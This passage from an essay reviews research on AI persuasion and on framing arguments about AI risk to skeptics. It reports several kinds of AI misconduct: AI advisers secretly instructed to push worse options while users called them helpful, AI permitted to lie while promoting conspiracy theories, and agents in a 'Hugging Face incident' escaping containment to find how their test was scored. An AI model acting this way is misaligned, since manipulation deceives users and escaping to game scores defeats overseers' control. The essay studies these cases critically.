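The arithmetic is as discouraging for her as it was for Nora's visitor. If Omar accepts that a finding is only a third as probable on his view as on hers, his odds fall from 99:1 to 33:1, which lowers his credence only from 99% to 97%. Both speakers should aim first to make the listener less certain. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but did not measurably strengthen those views, even when the AI was trying to.

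### Facts compared with stories

The best evidence on how to present an argument comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 1,290 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

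| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker. In that version the AI told many more stories, used more metaphors and appealed more to the harm that conspiracy beliefs do to others. In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic. A single message tailored to the participant's own reasons lowered it by 11.8 points.

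These results favour the updating account's advice to find out what the listener thinks and answer it with evidence. They are a less fair test of the leap account, because the storytelling AI was not allowed to reason, and a good description of a worldview contains plenty of facts. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so the first five versions in the table may not be equally good.

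The number of counterarguments people had already heard made no detectable difference to how much they changed their minds, but people who had found those counterarguments weak changed their minds less. Nora has heard the theoretical case and found it weak, so the speaker should expect a small effect and bring something she has not heard.

He should also avoid making her defend her number. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, assigned 900 people a side in short debates on topics such as school uniforms. In most conditions, people moved towards the side they had argued for. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, where nobody had to argue an assigned side, calling the exchange a debate did not make people harder to persuade. Arguing for a position may therefore be what makes them harder to persuade. A challenged skeptic often has to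 do this, while an audience member at a public event rarely does.

A presentation full of facts can also mislead, so persuading someone with impressive evidence doesn't show that the speaker is right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the AI to lie in both cases. The AI raised belief when it argued for the theory and lowered it when it argued against, and people rated the AI promoting the theory as more informative. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

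### One open conversation or eight weeks of hints

If a change of worldview takes time, a speaker might try to bring it about through gentle, repeated exposure. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a covert version of this approach on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

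Openness may not explain the difference. People seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert group may have seen very few arguments, whereas the open conversation was entirely about economic policy. The covert chatbot also argued about one policy and did not try to teach a worldview. Still, the experiment doesn't support dropping hints about AI for two months instead of having one serious conversation.

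The effect of that conversation may not last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that, in conversations about policy, AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points and human persuaders moved them by 7.3. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the effects had shrunk to 1.9 and 0.4 points.

### Tests of messages about AI risk

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people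 avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers that have no link to their own lives.

They were looking for messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, which is a different aim from changing people's estimates of the risk. Someone can sign a petition about jobs without coming to think extinction is more likely. The method also ranks messages only against each other, so the lowest-ranked theme might still have persuaded some people.

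In summer 2026 the message-testing firm Engagious got more promising results by describing an incident than by citing warnings. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the dangers that the July groups had dismissed as fearmongering seemed plausible to the August groups.

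Both accounts fit this result. A listener who thinks executives would give such warnings whether or not they were true assigns the warnings a likelihood ratio near 1, whereas a real escape is new evidence. But the incident also gave people something to picture, and participants began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the new script had itself brought up Hollywood. The firm reports no effect sizes, had no control group and changed other parts of the script between rounds. Participants who heard an optimistic script didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Omar's friend would therefore do better to describe a tolerable future than a miraculous one.

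*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured people's opinions before and after reading about AI. After reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, 97 people thought less well of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control, which is the question closest to AI risk. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, either in plain wording or in wording that described AI systems as if they were people. The choice of wording made little or no difference to their opinions, so a speaker probably won't change someone's picture of AI by saying "thinks" instead of "computes".

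### How far the results carry over

Nobody in these experiments started near zero, as Nora does. The conspiracy believers started at about 80 points out of 100, so their belief could fall a long way. A drop from 80.5% to 69.6% divides the odds by 1.8. Multiplying Nora's odds by 1.8 would move her from 0.1% to 0.18%, a change too small to show up on a scale from 0 to 100.

The subject matter also differs. An AI can answer a claim about a famous assassination with documents and dates, but neither side of a debate about AI risk can cite records of what future AI will do. The subject affects how far people's confidence falls, even among dubious beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which presented the AI to some people as a human expert, found that confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories but only 5 for other claims that experts reject, such as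 pseudoscience. Policy questions, like AI risk, have serious arguments on both sides, but people's answers to them also depend on their values.

Study participants also agree to listen and are usually paid to do so. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the world outside them. The findings about method are probably more reliable than the effect sizes. There is good reason to think a speaker should answer the listener's own doubts with facts, but very little to suggest that doing so would move Nora by ten points.

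### Does reframing bypass a person's judgment?

Even if a speaker could reliably change how someone sees AI, it might be wrong to do so. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. A new frame fits neither description well. The comparison with five-year-olds deceives nobody, but it is also harder to inspect than an ordinary reason. Nora can check the claim that an escape was three times as probable on one view as on the other, but she may never notice that she has begun to think of AIs as adults and of herself as a child. The frame would then have affected which reasons occur to her before she started to weigh them.

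The usual reply is that every presentation has a frame, so a rule against framing would rule out any discussion of AI. The speaker who asked Nora for likelihood ratios also framed his case when he picked the Hugging Face incident over millions of uneventful conversations with chatbots, and called it an escape rather than a security failure. Even a bare list of premises affects which outcome the listener thinks needs explaining.

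This reply is correct, but it does not excuse every frame. A doctor has to describe an operation's risks in some order, but she still wrongs her patient if she chooses the order to get consent. People can judge for themselves to the extent that they can notice a frame, set it aside and compare it with another. Speakers worried about AI may feel that an emergency leaves no time for this, but a skeptic who believes needless alarm will delay cures could say the same.

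A listener's satisfaction doesn't show that the speaker treated her fairly. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people asked an AI for advice on ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Two of the three AI advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These two made the odds of people preferring that option roughly five to eight times higher, yet 76% to 87% of participants called them helpful.

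### Tests a speaker can apply

The simplest test is to disclose the frame. Nora's visitor could say, "I think you should be more worried, and I'm going to describe AI as a new kind of agent rather than a tool." Saying so will probably make him less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 when a label said it was an AI. When participants also saw its instructions, which included hiding its goal, it moved them by only 6.3. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found in two experiments with 3,208 Americans that a short warning that AI can present information selectively also cut persuasion by about half.

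Disclosure made little difference in the conspiracy experiment, perhaps because the facts there were so one-sided that it hardly mattered who had chosen them. AI risk is probably more like the policy questions. A listener who learns that the speaker would have presented alarming facts anyway has good reason to discount them, though no experiment shows that the listener should discount them by half. A speaker who avoids the discount by keeping quiet about his purpose is relying on the listener not knowing it.

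He should also present the rival frame fairly, in words that someone who holds it would accept. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. A security engineer could say that a company built software to get high scores, contained it poorly, and found that it got out to look for the scoring rules. If Nora hears this version alongside the visitor's and still thinks that the incident is evidence about stronger systems, she has judged between the two. Omar's friend should do the same for him, and should be able to explain why a well-behaved chatbot does not reassure him.

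The hardest test is whether listeners would keep their new view after learning how the speaker produced it. Suppose Nora rises to 5% after hearing the August script, then learns that a firm rewrote it between focus groups because the first version had not frightened conservatives. The agents did break into Hugging Face, so she still has a fact to weigh. But the firm picked that incident for its effect, and she should ask what an equally careful search for reassuring incidents would have found. If her own ratio for the escape is still 3, she can defend 0.3%, but she would need another reason to go from there to 5%. If Omar's friend calmed him with a story she chose because it calms people, he should ask the same question about alarming incidents.
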